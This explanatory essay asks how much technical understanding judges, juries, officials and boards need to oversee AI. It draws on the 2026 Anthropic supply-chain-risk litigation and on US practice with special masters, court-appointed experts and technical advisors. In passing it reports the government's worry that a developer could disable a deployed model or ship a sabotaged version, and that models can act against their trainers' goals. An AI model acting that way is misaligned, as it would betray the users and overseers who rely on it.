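# How much technical understanding do non-expert overseers of AI need?

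## Who oversees AI without being a technical expert, and what help can they call on?

Non-expert oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who are not engineers judge, approve, audit or restrict AI systems and the companies that develop them. An overseer is any person or body with the authority to do any of these things, such as a judge, jury, agency official, legislative committee or company board. Judges and jurors have settled disputes over chemical patents and computer code for decades, and courts have developed ways to obtain the technical knowledge they lack. Courts, tribunals and agencies can use the same methods in AI adjudication, which means deciding disputes about AI systems.

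In March 2026, one such dispute came before Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court for northern California. The US Department of War had designated Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use of the model for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In a four-page memorandum, Emil Michael, an under secretary, argued among other things that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Whether a developer can do that to a model already running on someone else's computers is an engineering question rather than a legal one.

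The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the answer to a written declaration by an Anthropic executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy, which stated that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. Engineers also cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software; they have to train a new one to replace it. The government offered no rebuttal. MeriTalk reported that at a hearing in July, Judge Lin said she saw no evidence of "some kind of kill switch", and that by then the government was instead worried that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, largely on legal grounds: the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had misapplied a statute about covert sabotage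 to an open dispute over contract terms. She wrote that the declaration added clarity but that her conclusion did not depend on it.

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the same company under a broader 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority responded to the point about the kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using old versions forever. It also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The two courts needed to know different things about the technology, and did not really disagree about how it works. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United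 States Department of War* listed the appeal as still open in November.

### Who the overseers are

Judges are the overseers whose lack of technical training is easiest to document. In *Taming Patent*, a 2003 guide for US federal judges, Wiley points out that the selection process does not screen them for a background in science. Wiley, a law professor and California state judge, pictures the average federal judge as an able lawyer who may have studied history or English and may never have taken calculus.

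Many jurors lack legal training as well as technical expertise. In August 2025 a Miami jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a 2019 crash involving a Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. One of the issues the judge had left to the jury was whether Autopilot's design was defective, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone while the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend, and a judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

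The Anthropic case also involved officials and legislators. The Secretary of War signed the designation based on Michael's memorandum, although the Department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary and Michael was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The statute also required the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent discussed none. A company board is in a similar position when it decides whether to release or buy an AI product, because it usually depends on what its staff choose to report. Committee members and directors often hear from only one side, whereas a judge hears from two sides with opposite interests.

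### Why AI systems are hard to inspect

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If a payroll program computes overtime wrongly, an expert can usually find the lines responsible and show them to a court. The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude, comes instead from billions of numerical settings called weights. Engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a network of simple calculations, then run enormous quantities of text through it while the program adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the patterns in the text. Source code is often the best evidence in a software case. For a language model, it shows how the engineers built and ran the system but little about how the model will respond to a particular request. Nobody can read the weights the way they would read a written rule, though researchers can trace parts of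 what some of them do.

The training can also go wrong even if nobody wrote a mistake. According to the undisputed facts in Lin's order, language models can produce responses that conflict with their trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and the risk grows when a model takes actions with little human supervision.

Examiners can learn only so much from reading an AI system, so most evidence about it comes from testing it. Before the Department of War approves a new Claude model, the Department and outside cloud companies give it prompts that mimic real uses and compare its responses with baselines and with human answers. The results depend on the prompts, the number of attempts at each, the tools the model can use, the version tested, and which safeguards are switched on. In 2025, for example, US agencies were using versions of Claude with different safeguards.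 The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. National security agencies had a version tailored to government work, in which the monitoring safeguard could record risk scores but could not intervene. A tester who tried the same prompts on both might have correctly reported two different results for "Claude".

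At the appeal hearing in May, one judge called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it does not help an overseer tell one company from another. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model.

### Seven oversight tasks

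How much an overseer of AI needs to understand the technology depends on the task. Seven tasks make up most of the job.

1. Framing the question, which means settling what exactly the overseer needs to find out. Asking whether Anthropic could reach into a deployed model led to one line of evidence. Asking what it might build into the next version led to another.
2. Obtaining access to evidence. The developer usually holds the code, weights, test results and logs, and employs the people who can interpret them. The government's file on Anthropic contained nothing on how a "backdoor" into Claude might work. At the March hearing it said that an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.
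3. Explaining the technology. Someone had to tell Lin that a new Claude model replaces the old one instead of patching it.
4. Finding faults, in the sense of looking for defects that nobody has yet pointed out. The people who test each model before the Department approves it do this work. A good explainer may be bad at it.
5. Weighing conflicting experts. Lin was largely spared this, because nobody contradicted Ramasamy. It is common elsewhere, and Hartman and Krevans (2013), in *Counsel Courts Keep*, compare it to judging an argument between two people in a foreign language. In the Miami case, Tesla argued after the trial that no reliable expert evidence supported the verdict.
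6. Applying a legal or moral standard. The 2018 law speaks of someone who might "manipulate" a product. The appeals court's majority held that bad motives were irrelevant, while the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the word required intentional subversion and deceit. No engineer could have settled that for them.
7. Checking compliance over time. In March the Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and somebody then has to find out whether Claude is still running inside a contractor's software. Where an order requires a developer to change a model, every new version raises the question again.

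### Patents and patent claims

Much of the experience with these tasks comes from patent cases, so a little patent law is necessary. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, twenty years according to Wiley. Anyone else who makes, uses or sells the invention infringes the patent, and the owner can sue. The patent document ends with one or more claims, each a sentence stating precisely what the inventor owns. A court decides whether a product infringes by breaking the claim into its elements and checking whether the product has all of them.

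Wiley gives the example of a patent on a fur sink, with the claim "A wash basin lined with fur." A rival sells a basin lined with synthetic fur. It is plainly a wash basin, so the case depends on whether "fur" means only natural fur. Deciding what the words of a patent claim mean is called claim construction. Since the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Markman v. Westview Instruments*, this has been the job of the judge, not the jury, and the judge has to read the words as a person skilled in the field would. A judge can manage this for a sink, but the real patents Wiley lists include one on chips that turn an analog voltage into binary data using "a delta-sigma modulator and a digital decimation filter".

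The judge also cannot count on either side to propose the right answer. In a case about groundwater, the patent owner's expert said that a "well" was any device giving access to the water, and the other side's expert said it had to both monitor and inject. The trial judge chose the second reading. The appeals court chose a third, a structure for monitoring, injecting or both, which the owner had first proposed at oral argument on appeal. The same court later restricted such late changes of position, but it continued to review claim construction without deference to the trial judge. This lack of deference is one reason researchers often use the reversal rate, the share of rulings that a higher court overturns, as a rough measure of error.

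### The forms of help

A party expert is a witness whom one side chooses and pays, and who gives an opinion in support of that side's case. The other side can cross-examine the expert and call one of its own. US courts ordinarily get technical knowledge this way.

A court-appointed expert is also a witness, but the judge chooses the expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706 and may ask the parties to suggest names. The expert must tell both sides their findings, and either side can depose the expert (question them under oath before trial) and cross-examine them at trial. The parties share the cost.

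A technical advisor explains the technology to the judge but does not give evidence. The two normally talk in private and without cross-examination. One appeals court, in a passage that Hartman and Krevans quote, described the advisor's role as a "sounding board" and called it a near-to-last resort.

A secondee is a specialist whom one organization lends to another for a time, as when a patent office lends an examiner to a court. The secondee works alongside the judges or officials day to day, often on many cases.

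Special masters have more power. A US court appoints one under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53 to manage part of a case or recommend rulings, and the appointing order sets the limits of the master's authority. The master, typically a lawyer and not a scientist, can hold hearings and issue orders. The parties can object, and the judge then usually decides the disputed points from scratch.

A technically qualified judge has scientific or engineering training, sits beside legally trained judges, and has a full vote. Some European patent courts have such judges, but US federal trial courts do not.

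A technical committee is a standing body of experts that monitors whether a company complies with a court order. It starts work after the trial ends and may continue for years.

An AI auditor independently examines an AI system or its developer against stated criteria. An audit can take place without a lawsuit, and the company being examined often chooses and pays the auditor.

| Form of help | Who picks them | Who hears them | Can the parties question them? | Do they decide anything? |
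|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party expert | One side | Judge, jury and the other side | Yes, by cross-examination | No |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, sometimes from the parties' nominations | Both sides, and the judge or jury if the expert testifies | Yes, by deposition and cross-examination | No |
| Technical advisor | The judge | The judge alone | Normally not | No |
| Secondee | The lending and receiving bodies | The judges or officials they work with | Normally not | Normally not |
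| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | The parties and the judge | They can argue before the master and object to the rulings | Yes, subject to the judge's review |
| Technically qualified judge | Whoever appoints judges | Fellow judges, in private | No | Yes, by voting |
| Technical committee | Depends on the order; often the enforcer and the company | The enforcer, the company and sometimes the court | Depends on the order | Usually not; it reports |
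| Auditor | Often the company, sometimes a regulator | Whoever commissioned the audit, sometimes the public | Only if the contract, a regulator or a court provides for it | It gives a verdict, which binds nobody unless a law or contract makes it count |

US judges can appoint several kinds of neutral helpers, and the written rules are stricter for those with more formal power. Hartman and Krevans note that Rule 53 places many conditions on special masters, Rule 706 places only a few on court-appointed experts, and no federal rule covers technical advisors. But an advisor who decides nothing may still influence how a judge understands the whole case, and the parties may never learn what the advisor said.

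Overseers also differ in how much of this help they can get. A judge can use most of it. An agency can hire engineers, borrow staff from other organizations or demand an audit, and a board can commission an audit if it thinks to. Jurors have only the witnesses the parties call and the judge admits.

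## What do special masters and court-appointed experts do, and how far do judges follow them?

A special master does part of the judge's work, whereas a court-appointed expert gives evidence that the judge or jury can reject. US judges seldom appoint either. When they do, they nearly always adopt the master's recommendations or reach a result that fits the expert's advice. This may be because the advice is good or because the judges could not have told if it was bad, and studies of these appointments only partly separate the two explanations.

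### What the rules allow

Rule 53, whose current text appears in CustomsMobile's *Rule 53. Masters*, lets a judge appoint a master for any duties the parties consent to. Without their consent, the judge can still hand over pretrial and post-trial matters if no available judge could deal with them effectively and in time. At the trial itself, a master appointed without consent can hear evidence and recommend findings of fact only on issues that no jury will decide, and only if the case involves an accounting, a difficult calculation of damages or "some exceptional condition".

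The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States* describes some masters who mediate between the parties, some who decide disputes over the exchange of evidence, and some who only keep the case moving and decide nothing about its merits. The judge usually decides disputed points afresh, but the parties can agree to make a master's findings of fact harder to overturn or, in some appointments, final. The judge normally overturns procedural rulings, such as deadlines, only if the master has abused their discretion.

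Under Rule 706, a judge can appoint an expert at one side's request or unprompted, and can choose someone neither side nominated, as long as that person agrees to serve. Any party can cross-examine the expert, including the one that called the expert to testify, and in most civil cases the judge decides how the parties split the fee. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, notes that the judge can decide whether to tell the jury who appointed the expert, and that the parties can still call their own experts.

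### What a judge cannot delegate

A dispute over Microsoft's web browser tested how much of a technical case a judge could delegate to a special master. In a settlement with the Department of Justice in the mid-1990s, Microsoft had agreed not to make computer manufacturers take one product as a condition of licensing another, but had kept the right to develop "integrated products". In 1997 the Department accused Microsoft of breaking the agreement by requiring manufacturers to install Internet Explorer with Windows 95. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, as special master to take evidence and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law on the issues in the case.

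Microsoft (1997) objected, arguing that Lessig's published writings showed why the parties should be able to look into a candidate's biases before an appointment. The Department of Justice replied that Lessig knew both law and technology well, and that a purely technical expert would be no use in supervising a fast, complicated exchange of evidence. The appeals court halted Lessig's work in February 1998, according to Microsoft (1998), and cancelled the appointment that June.

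The D.C. Circuit (1998) accepted that masters could supervise the exchange of evidence or compliance with an order. Lessig's job was different because nobody had yet decided what the settlement allowed. The court said Jackson had imposed "a surrogate judge" on parties who had not agreed to one. The government argued that the technology made the case exceptional, but the court cited a 1957 Supreme Court decision that treated complexity as a reason for an experienced judge, rather than a temporary substitute, to hear a case. The court did not rule on the complaint that Lessig was biased.

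The appeals court also doubted that the case was as technical as it looked. The settlement was in plain English, and any ambiguity came from uncertainty about what the parties had intended. The court read the "integrated products" clause in a way that required little technical analysis. Microsoft only had to make a plausible claim that combining the browser with Windows brought some advantage that a customer could not get by buying the two separately and putting them together. The court said that applying this test "does not require a software expert".

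A lay overseer can handle a technical dispute this way, by choosing a legal test that requires less technical understanding. The approach has a drawback. Judge Patricia Wald agreed about the master, but wrote in a separate opinion that the test was too easy for Microsoft to pass. The majority also still relied on some technical evidence. It cited evidence in the parties' files that Windows 95 would not start without Internet Explorer's code, and that the browser had only four lines of programming apart from code it shared with the operating system. It left both points open to correction on a fuller record.

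If a case did lead a judge into "deep technological mysteries", the court preferred a Rule 706 expert, because both sides could cross-examine one. At the time, Rule 53 required judges in trials without a jury to accept a master's factual findings unless they were clearly wrong, which made Lessig's appointment look even more like a transfer of the judge's job. Judges now review those findings afresh if a party objects. The rule's drafters also deleted a sentence calling masters "the exception and not the rule", but according to the Colorado Judicial Branch, they considered the remaining requirement of an "exceptional condition" an equivalent limit on trial masters. A judge would still have to meet that requirement to give a master a whole AI case without the parties' consent.

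### What masters do in patent cases

Kesan and Ball (2009) wrote *A Study of the Role and Impact of Special Masters* for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to examine how judges use masters in patent litigation. The Center's staff started with the 5,550 patent cases that ended in federal trial courts in 2005 and 2006. They searched each case's docket, the running list of its filings and orders, for the words "special master" and found 116 cases, about 2% of the total. Excluding 27 cases in which no judge appointed a master and four in which the master's work did not affect the case left 85.

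An earlier count by Thomas Willging and colleagues, which Kesan and Ball cite, found similar results. Courts formally considered appointing a master in 0.27% of the more than 400,000 federal cases that ended in 1997 and 1998, and in 2.7% of the patent cases. These counts are at least two decades old, so they are a poor guide to how often judges appoint masters today.

Most of the special masters whom judges chose had technical training. Kesan and Ball identified 44 masters, all but one of them lawyers, and 25 listed patent law as a specialty. Of the 37 whose undergraduate subject they could find, 34 had studied engineering, computer science or another technical field. Eight had technical graduate degrees. The average master had left law school about thirty years before the case began. Six were retired judges, and six had clerked at the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent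 cases.

Masters worked on claim construction in 34 of the 85 cases and on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, in 27. Ten dealt with whether a product infringed and seven with whether the patent was valid. They wrote reports or recommendations in 59 cases and presided over claim construction hearings in 23. Technical training helps in claim construction, where a master interprets the patent, but it may matter less in discovery, where a master might have to decide whether a document is legally privileged.

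Kesan and Ball obtained 56 orders appointing special masters. Judges stated the master's duties in all of them, but explained how they would review the work in only 22 and listed the materials the master had to keep as a record in 15. Rule 53 requires both of these checks.

Judges adopted the master's report unchanged in 22 cases, adopted it with changes in five and rejected it in one. Kesan and Ball take this as a sign that judges found the reports useful, and it probably is. But masters wrote reports in 59 cases, so these 28 are fewer than half, and some of the others may have settled before the judge had to act. Adoption is also a weak test of accuracy, since a judge who needs a master to understand the technology is poorly equipped to spot the master's technical mistakes.

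### Did the masters reduce errors?

Kesan and Ball looked to appeals for a better test. Higher courts at least partly reversed the trial court in three of the 83 cases (3.6%) in which a judge had appointed a master, though the study elsewhere counts 85 such cases. For comparison, they took 1,560 patent cases that had lasted more than 1,000 days, reasoning that long cases are complex. Higher courts reversed rulings in 183 of those (11.7%).

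| | Cases with a master | Patent cases over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 83 | 1,560 |
| Cases with an appeal | 8 (about 10%) | About 20% |
| Cases with at least a partial reversal | 3 (3.6%) | 183 (11.7%) |
| Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly | 38% | About 40% |

The gap looks large, and Kesan and Ball calculate that chance alone would produce it less than one time in a hundred. But the last row is evidence against reading it as a gain in accuracy, because once a party appealed, appeals courts were about as likely to overturn the ruling with a master as without one. Cases with masters did better overall because fewer losing parties appealed. The parties who didn't appeal may have found the rulings convincing, but parties who are willing to work with a master may also be less inclined to appeal, and judges did not assign masters at random.

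The numbers are also very small. Only eight of the cases with a master led to an appeal, and only three of those appeals concerned something the master had worked on. The appeals court at least partly reversed the trial judge in two of the three. A higher court reviewed only one of the 34 rulings on claim construction, the masters' main task, and found it partly wrong.

The comparison group is also a poor match. About half of the cases with a master ended in less than 1,000 days, so Kesan and Ball compared a mix of long and short cases with only long ones. At least fifteen cases involved a single plaintiff who sued a series of companies, with the same master each time. Counting these as one case would barely change the 3.6% figure, but the figure would rest on fewer independent cases. The figures for long cases are also hard to reconcile. If about 20% of them had an appeal, and about 40%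 of appeals succeeded, the reversal rate should be near 8% rather than 11.7%, unless many cases had several appeals.

Kesan and Ball warn that they cannot establish causation, and that eight appeals may be too few to support any meaningful conclusion. Their study is good evidence of who masters are and what they do, but it does not show that masters make patent rulings more accurate.

### Why judges rarely appoint experts

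Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, wrote to all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 (20%) had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and just over half of those had done so only once. They estimated about 225 appointments in all. Computer searches of published opinions had found only 47 cases in which a court appointed an expert or discussed the idea at length, so reported cases understate how often courts appoint experts. Still, the practice was uncommon. Twenty years later Sidak (2013), who had served as a judge's neutral damages expert in a patent case, called it "rarely employed" in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*.

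Of the judges who answered the question, 87% thought court-appointed experts could help in at least some cases, and more than half named patent cases. When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 described them as an extraordinary step and 39 mentioned respect for a system in which the parties present the evidence. Appointments could also be hard to arrange, because judges often noticed the need only on the eve of trial, and there was no easy way to pay the expert if one party was poor.

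Medical experts, the largest group of appointed experts, usually resolved a conflict between the parties' doctors. In patent and trade secret cases, judges more often wanted someone to interpret technical information, much as a technical advisor does. One judge who had never appointed an expert found that just raising the possibility led lawyers to settle or to tone down their own experts' positions.

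### Why agreement need not be deference

Cecil and Willging also interviewed judges who had appointed experts, and asked whether the disputed issue had been resolved in line with the expert's advice. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said it had and two said it had not. Another two said the expert had explained the technology without giving advice, and three had combined the expert's information with other evidence.

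Both departures came in trials without a jury, and both judges decided on legal grounds. One judge settled the question of remedy differently, and the other ruled that the plaintiff had not met the burden of proof. Cecil and Willging heard of only one judge who actually disagreed with an appointed expert.

This is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because the judges had turned to an expert when the ordinary evidence was inadequate. Half of the 36 judges who discussed their concerns said that one or both sides had failed to offer credible expert testimony. In 13 of 45 cases, at least one side had called no expert, typically because it could not afford one. In other cases, well-qualified witnesses contradicted each other on almost every point. If there is no usable evidence on a question, or if the evidence is evenly balanced, any competent independent opinion will probably decide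 it.

One judge had to decide whether a planned school for children with multiple disabilities would stand on a seismic fault. The judge thought the leading experts on both sides had become advocates. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but considered that unfair because the defendants had blocked the kind of testing that might have settled the question. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed construction. The result matched the expert's advice, but the judge relied on new evidence that the expert knew how to get.

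Twenty-one of the 51 judges also volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor in the outcome, or even the most important one. Fourteen of them said the opinion gave them a context for understanding the parties' evidence. This is reassuring, but the judges were describing their own decisions, and Cecil and Willging had no independent way to check whether the experts were right.

Less reassuringly, judges often found experts through personal and professional contacts, and the parties typically took no part in nominating them. One judge called an expert "probably the most wonderful man I ever met". The D.C. Circuit later relied on cross-examination as a safeguard. It took place in most trials and hearings where the expert testified, but no judge suggested that it had unsettled anyone. The parties formally deposed the expert in only about one case in four.

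### Juries and the court's own expert

Lawyers who oppose these appointments worry most that jurors may stop thinking for themselves when they hear that the judge chose a witness. The official notes to Rule 706 mention a fear that appointed experts acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility". Cecil and Willging collected a dozen jury trials in which such an expert had testified, and in most of them the judge thought the expert had dominated. In one, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who claimed that their working conditions had injured them. The jury followed the doctor's finding on each of them, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the company.

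In laboratory work by Nancy Brekke and colleagues, however, mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert's testimony no more weight than testimony from a party's expert (*Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, 1991). Cecil and Willging cite this work, and such results made them wary of overstating what the judges had told them.

Both findings could be right. The experiments suggest that the label "court-appointed" adds little by itself. In a real trial the expert usually has other advantages, such as having examined every worker or testifying after two paid witnesses have cancelled each other out. A judge cannot easily tell whether the appointment or the evidence impressed the jury, and a dozen trials, most of them known only through the judge's memory, cannot settle the question.

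### Copied code: *Computer Associates v. Altai*

Software disputes show in more detail what an appointed expert can contribute. Pratt (1991), in *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc*, had to compare two components, ADAPTER and OSCAR, that each let a job-scheduling program run on different IBM operating systems. Claude Arney, a programmer, took the source code of ADAPTER when he left Computer Associates for Altai, and used it to write about 30% of OSCAR, Altai's component. Altai said it learned of this only when Computer Associates sued in 1988.

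Altai then locked the original code away and had eight other programmers rewrite OSCAR without talking to Arney or seeing his version. Nobody disputed the original copying. The difficult question was whether the rewritten OSCAR was still similar enough to ADAPTER to infringe its copyright. Few lines still matched, so the answer depended on how the two programs were organized.

Judge George Pratt was to decide the case without a jury and expected a lot of conflicting technical evidence. He appointed Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with both sides' consent. Davis's report analysed the programs and assessed the parties' experts, and both sides cross-examined him at length.

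Pratt could split the question of similarity into parts. He compared the programs' code, the lists of data passed between their parts, the services they requested, and their general outlines. At each level he asked whether the two were alike and, if so, whether copyright protected what they shared. Virtually no lines of code were still identical. The services overlapped because both programs had to work with the same operating systems. The outlines looked alike, but they were so simple that anyone familiar with the programs would have drawn them the same way. Pratt ruled that the new OSCAR did not infringe. A lay judge can decide points like these once someone has explained how the programs work.

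Computer Associates argued on appeal that Pratt had relied too heavily on Davis's "personal opinions". In 1992 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, rejected that argument. It called Davis's opinion "instrumental in dismantling the intricacies of computer science", but found that Pratt had still decided the facts himself.

The court had to loosen an older rule to reach that result. In cases about music or novels, an ordinary listener or reader judges whether copying has gone too far, and experts may not testify on that point. The court thought programs were likely to be "somewhat impenetrable by lay observers", so it let trial judges decide how much expert help they needed. According to Menell, courts have allowed expert witnesses in nearly all software copyright cases since the 1980s.

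The appeals judges also corrected Pratt's method. He had set aside the unprotected parts of OSCAR, the allegedly infringing program. They held that a court should first set aside the unprotected parts of the original program, here ADAPTER, and then look for what remains in the other one. Otherwise the court might overlook a small but vital piece of copying. The correction did not change the result. The mistake concerned what copyright protects, so even an excellent technical expert could have left it uncorrected.

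### Damages: *Oracle v. Google*

The court-appointed expert in *Oracle v. Google* was an economist, and Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeatedly overruled him. Oracle sued in 2010, claiming that Google had infringed its patents and copyrights in the Java programming platform when Google built its Android phone operating system. Alsup wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion Regarding Rule 706 Expert* that Oracle's expert valued a licence at $1.4 billion to $6.1 billion, while Google argued for nothing, or at most about $100 million.

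Alsup told the parties in July 2011 that he was considering a neutral expert who would testify to the jury rather than advise him in confidence. He invited objections and asked the two sides to agree on candidates. They could not agree until he dropped a requirement that the candidates live in the district. He met the two nominees with the lawyers present and chose James Kearl of Brigham Young University. An unpaid lawyer helped draft the terms. Each side would pay half of Kearl's bills and could cross-examine him. The process took about two months and gave the parties much more say than they had in most of the appointments Cecil and Willging studied.

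Kearl reported in March 2012, and both sides asked the judge to exclude parts of the report. His most striking opinion was that the few patents and copyrights in dispute were worth as much as Oracle's whole collection of mobile Java rights. He compared Google to someone who buys a 100-page magazine to read one page, which is worth the full price to them. He prefaced the opinion with "Setting aside what the law may require".

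In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Daubert Motions Against Dr. James Kearl*, Alsup explained that the law required damages to reflect a hypothetical licence covering only what Google had actually infringed. He struck out two of Kearl's three explanations, which assumed that Google would have bought either an option on the whole collection or insurance against later lawsuits. He left the third for further argument. Alsup did not need to be a better economist than Kearl to make this ruling, because the flaw lay in a legal assumption and Google's lawyers had identified it.

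Courthouse News reported that the first jury found Google had infringed but could not agree on whether its copying was "fair use", which the law permits. Before the retrial, Oracle tried to remove Kearl because he had since testified for Samsung in a patent case against Apple, and Google was helping to pay for another part of Samsung's defence. Alsup (2015), in *Order Denying Oracle's Motion to Disqualify Rule 706 Expert*, found that Kearl had worked only on the value of Samsung's patents in Apple's products and offered no opinion about Android. Rule 706 does not mention neutrality, and Alsup found no guidance from his own appeals court on how to assess it. He kept Kearl, partly because Oracle's own expert had needed three attempts to produce a usable damages study.

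Both sides challenged Kearl's updated analysis before the second trial. In *Memorandum Opinion re Motions in Limine Concerning Rule 706 Expert* (2016), Judge Alsup excluded testimony based on a statistical model because none of the experts in the case could test the data behind it. A judge doesn't need to be able to check a result personally to ask whether anyone can. Alsup let Kearl testify about certain advertising costs, although the parties disagreed over whether Google had counted them twice. Kearl thought Oracle's expert was probably mistaken, but he treated the dispute as a question of fact for the jury and offered to adjust his figures to match its finding.

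In 2021 the Supreme Court held that Google's copying was fair use, so there were no damages to calculate and no jury had to choose between the rival estimates.

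## What happens when a technical adviser speaks to the judge in private?

In *Oracle v. Google*, lawyers for both sides could read the court-appointed economist's report and point out its flaws. A technical adviser's mistakes are harder to catch, because neither side hears the advice. US appeals courts allow such private advice in unusually complex cases and have recommended safeguards, but the parties can seldom tell whether an adviser has followed them. Courts in Japan and China have technical specialists on staff. Some come from the patent office, whose decisions the same courts review.

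### An economist in the judge's chambers

US appeals courts first dealt squarely with technical advisors in a medical negligence case. A Navy doctor's mistakes during Heather Reilly's birth in 1984 left her with severe brain damage. The government admitted liability, so the dispute was about how much it owed. The trial judge had to estimate 70 years of care costs and lost earnings for a child who had never worked. Her parents' experts disagreed with each other on some points, and the government offered little evidence of its own.

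In *Reilly v. United States* (Pettine, 1988), the judge described telephoning economists at nearby universities to find an adviser. The first, at Brown University, had already discussed the case with the parents' lawyer, so the judge ended the call. He later chose Arthur Mead of the University of Rhode Island. The judge had not told either side that he was looking for an adviser, and the government found out only because one of its lawyers happened to telephone the same Brown professor. Mead met with the judge twice, briefly, and the judge then awarded about $11 million.

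Pettine listed five things an advisor might do: translate the jargon, set out the experts' disagreement, relate it to the wider science, give an opinion on the technical facts, and even run experiments. On appeal, Selya (1988) took a narrower view in *Reilly v. United States*. An advisor may help the judge understand the "jargon and theory" in the testimony and think through the technical problems, but may not contribute evidence, look for facts outside the case or give advice on the law. These limits rule out experiments, but it is less clear whether they rule out opinions. Pettine had said he wanted help reconciling two experts who took opposite positions, and Selya considered this a proper use of an advisor. But an advisor who gives that help will often reveal which expert the advisor believes.

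The government complained that it could not cross-examine Mead, and that without written instructions or a report nobody could tell whether he had overstepped his role. Selya answered that Rule 706 covers only expert witnesses, and that Mead was not one. He accepted Pettine's own account of the meetings, which was consistent with the written judgment, where Pettine had rejected the government's figures because of weaknesses in its expert's testimony. The government had also raised no objection until after it lost.

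Selya expected suitable cases to be "hen's-teeth rare". He advised judges to name the advisor beforehand, let the parties object, and set out the advisor's duties in writing or in front of the lawyers. Afterwards, the advisor should sign a sworn written statement (an affidavit) that they had kept to those duties.

### An advisor accused of bias

Twelve years later, the Ninth Circuit's *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000) involved an advisor whose neutrality was disputed. The plaintiffs claimed that California's basic skills test for teachers was discriminatory. The trial judge had to decide whether the test measured skills the jobs required, and appointed Stephen Klein, a specialist in validating tests, as an advisor. Klein was to read the briefs and the experts' testimony, attend court while the experts gave evidence, and confer with the judge in private.

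The plaintiffs objected that Klein had worked closely with the state commission they were suing, and with William Mehrens, one of the state's main experts. The judge overruled the objection and promised that they could examine Klein fully about his views. But the judge never called Klein to testify, so the plaintiffs could not examine him.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling for California. Its majority said that without evidence of impropriety it would "assume that the district court did its job properly". Judge Tashima, dissenting, thought this was backwards, because the lack of evidence prevented the court from reviewing Klein's role. Klein might have discredited one side's expert, told the judge that the test was valid, or merely checked a draft for technical slips. There was no proof that he was biased, but nobody had properly looked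 for any. His link to Mehrens mattered because the majority cited Mehrens's evidence when it upheld the test.

Trial judges had defended private advice by comparing an adviser to a law clerk, a young lawyer who helps a judge with research. Tashima pointed out that a judge knows enough law to recognize a clerk's bad advice, but not enough science to recognize an adviser's.

### A microprocessor patent

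In the third case, TechSearch owned a patent on a microprocessor that could imitate another kind. In its normal mode, the chip used instructions of a fixed length. When it imitated another chip, it used longer instructions, and the extra bits changed what the original ones did. TechSearch claimed that Intel's P6 chips infringed the patent because they could run programs written for older Intel chips.

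The trial judge appointed Dr. Hearn as technical advisor and issued a detailed order. Hearn agreed not to investigate the case independently, provide evidence, or contact any party or witness. He was to file an affidavit before he started and another at the end confirming that he had complied. The judge later ruled for Intel without a trial, on the ground that no reasonable jury could find infringement.

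TechSearch suspected that Hearn had done his own research, but it had little evidence beyond his bills for computer equipment, software, "research" and telephone calls. He had also never filed the second affidavit. Gajarsa (2002), in *TechSearch, L.L.C. v. Intel Corp*, wrote for the Federal Circuit that the bills did not show independent experiments and that the missing affidavit did not justify a reversal. Ninth Circuit procedural law applied, and the trial judge had appointed Hearn before that court had said much about safeguards.

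The appeals judges could check the result without knowing what Hearn had said. TechSearch did not dispute that the P6 handled old and new instructions in the same format, so the chip lacked the second mode with longer instructions that the patent required. Judge Dyk still thought Hearn may have influenced the trial judge's analysis too heavily, and that the trial judge may have settled factual disputes that should have gone to trial. He agreed with the outcome because each claim failed on at least one ground that did not raise this concern.

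### Four safeguards

Gajarsa drew four safeguards from Tashima's dissent. The Ninth Circuit later endorsed Tashima's list but did not require judges to follow it strictly.

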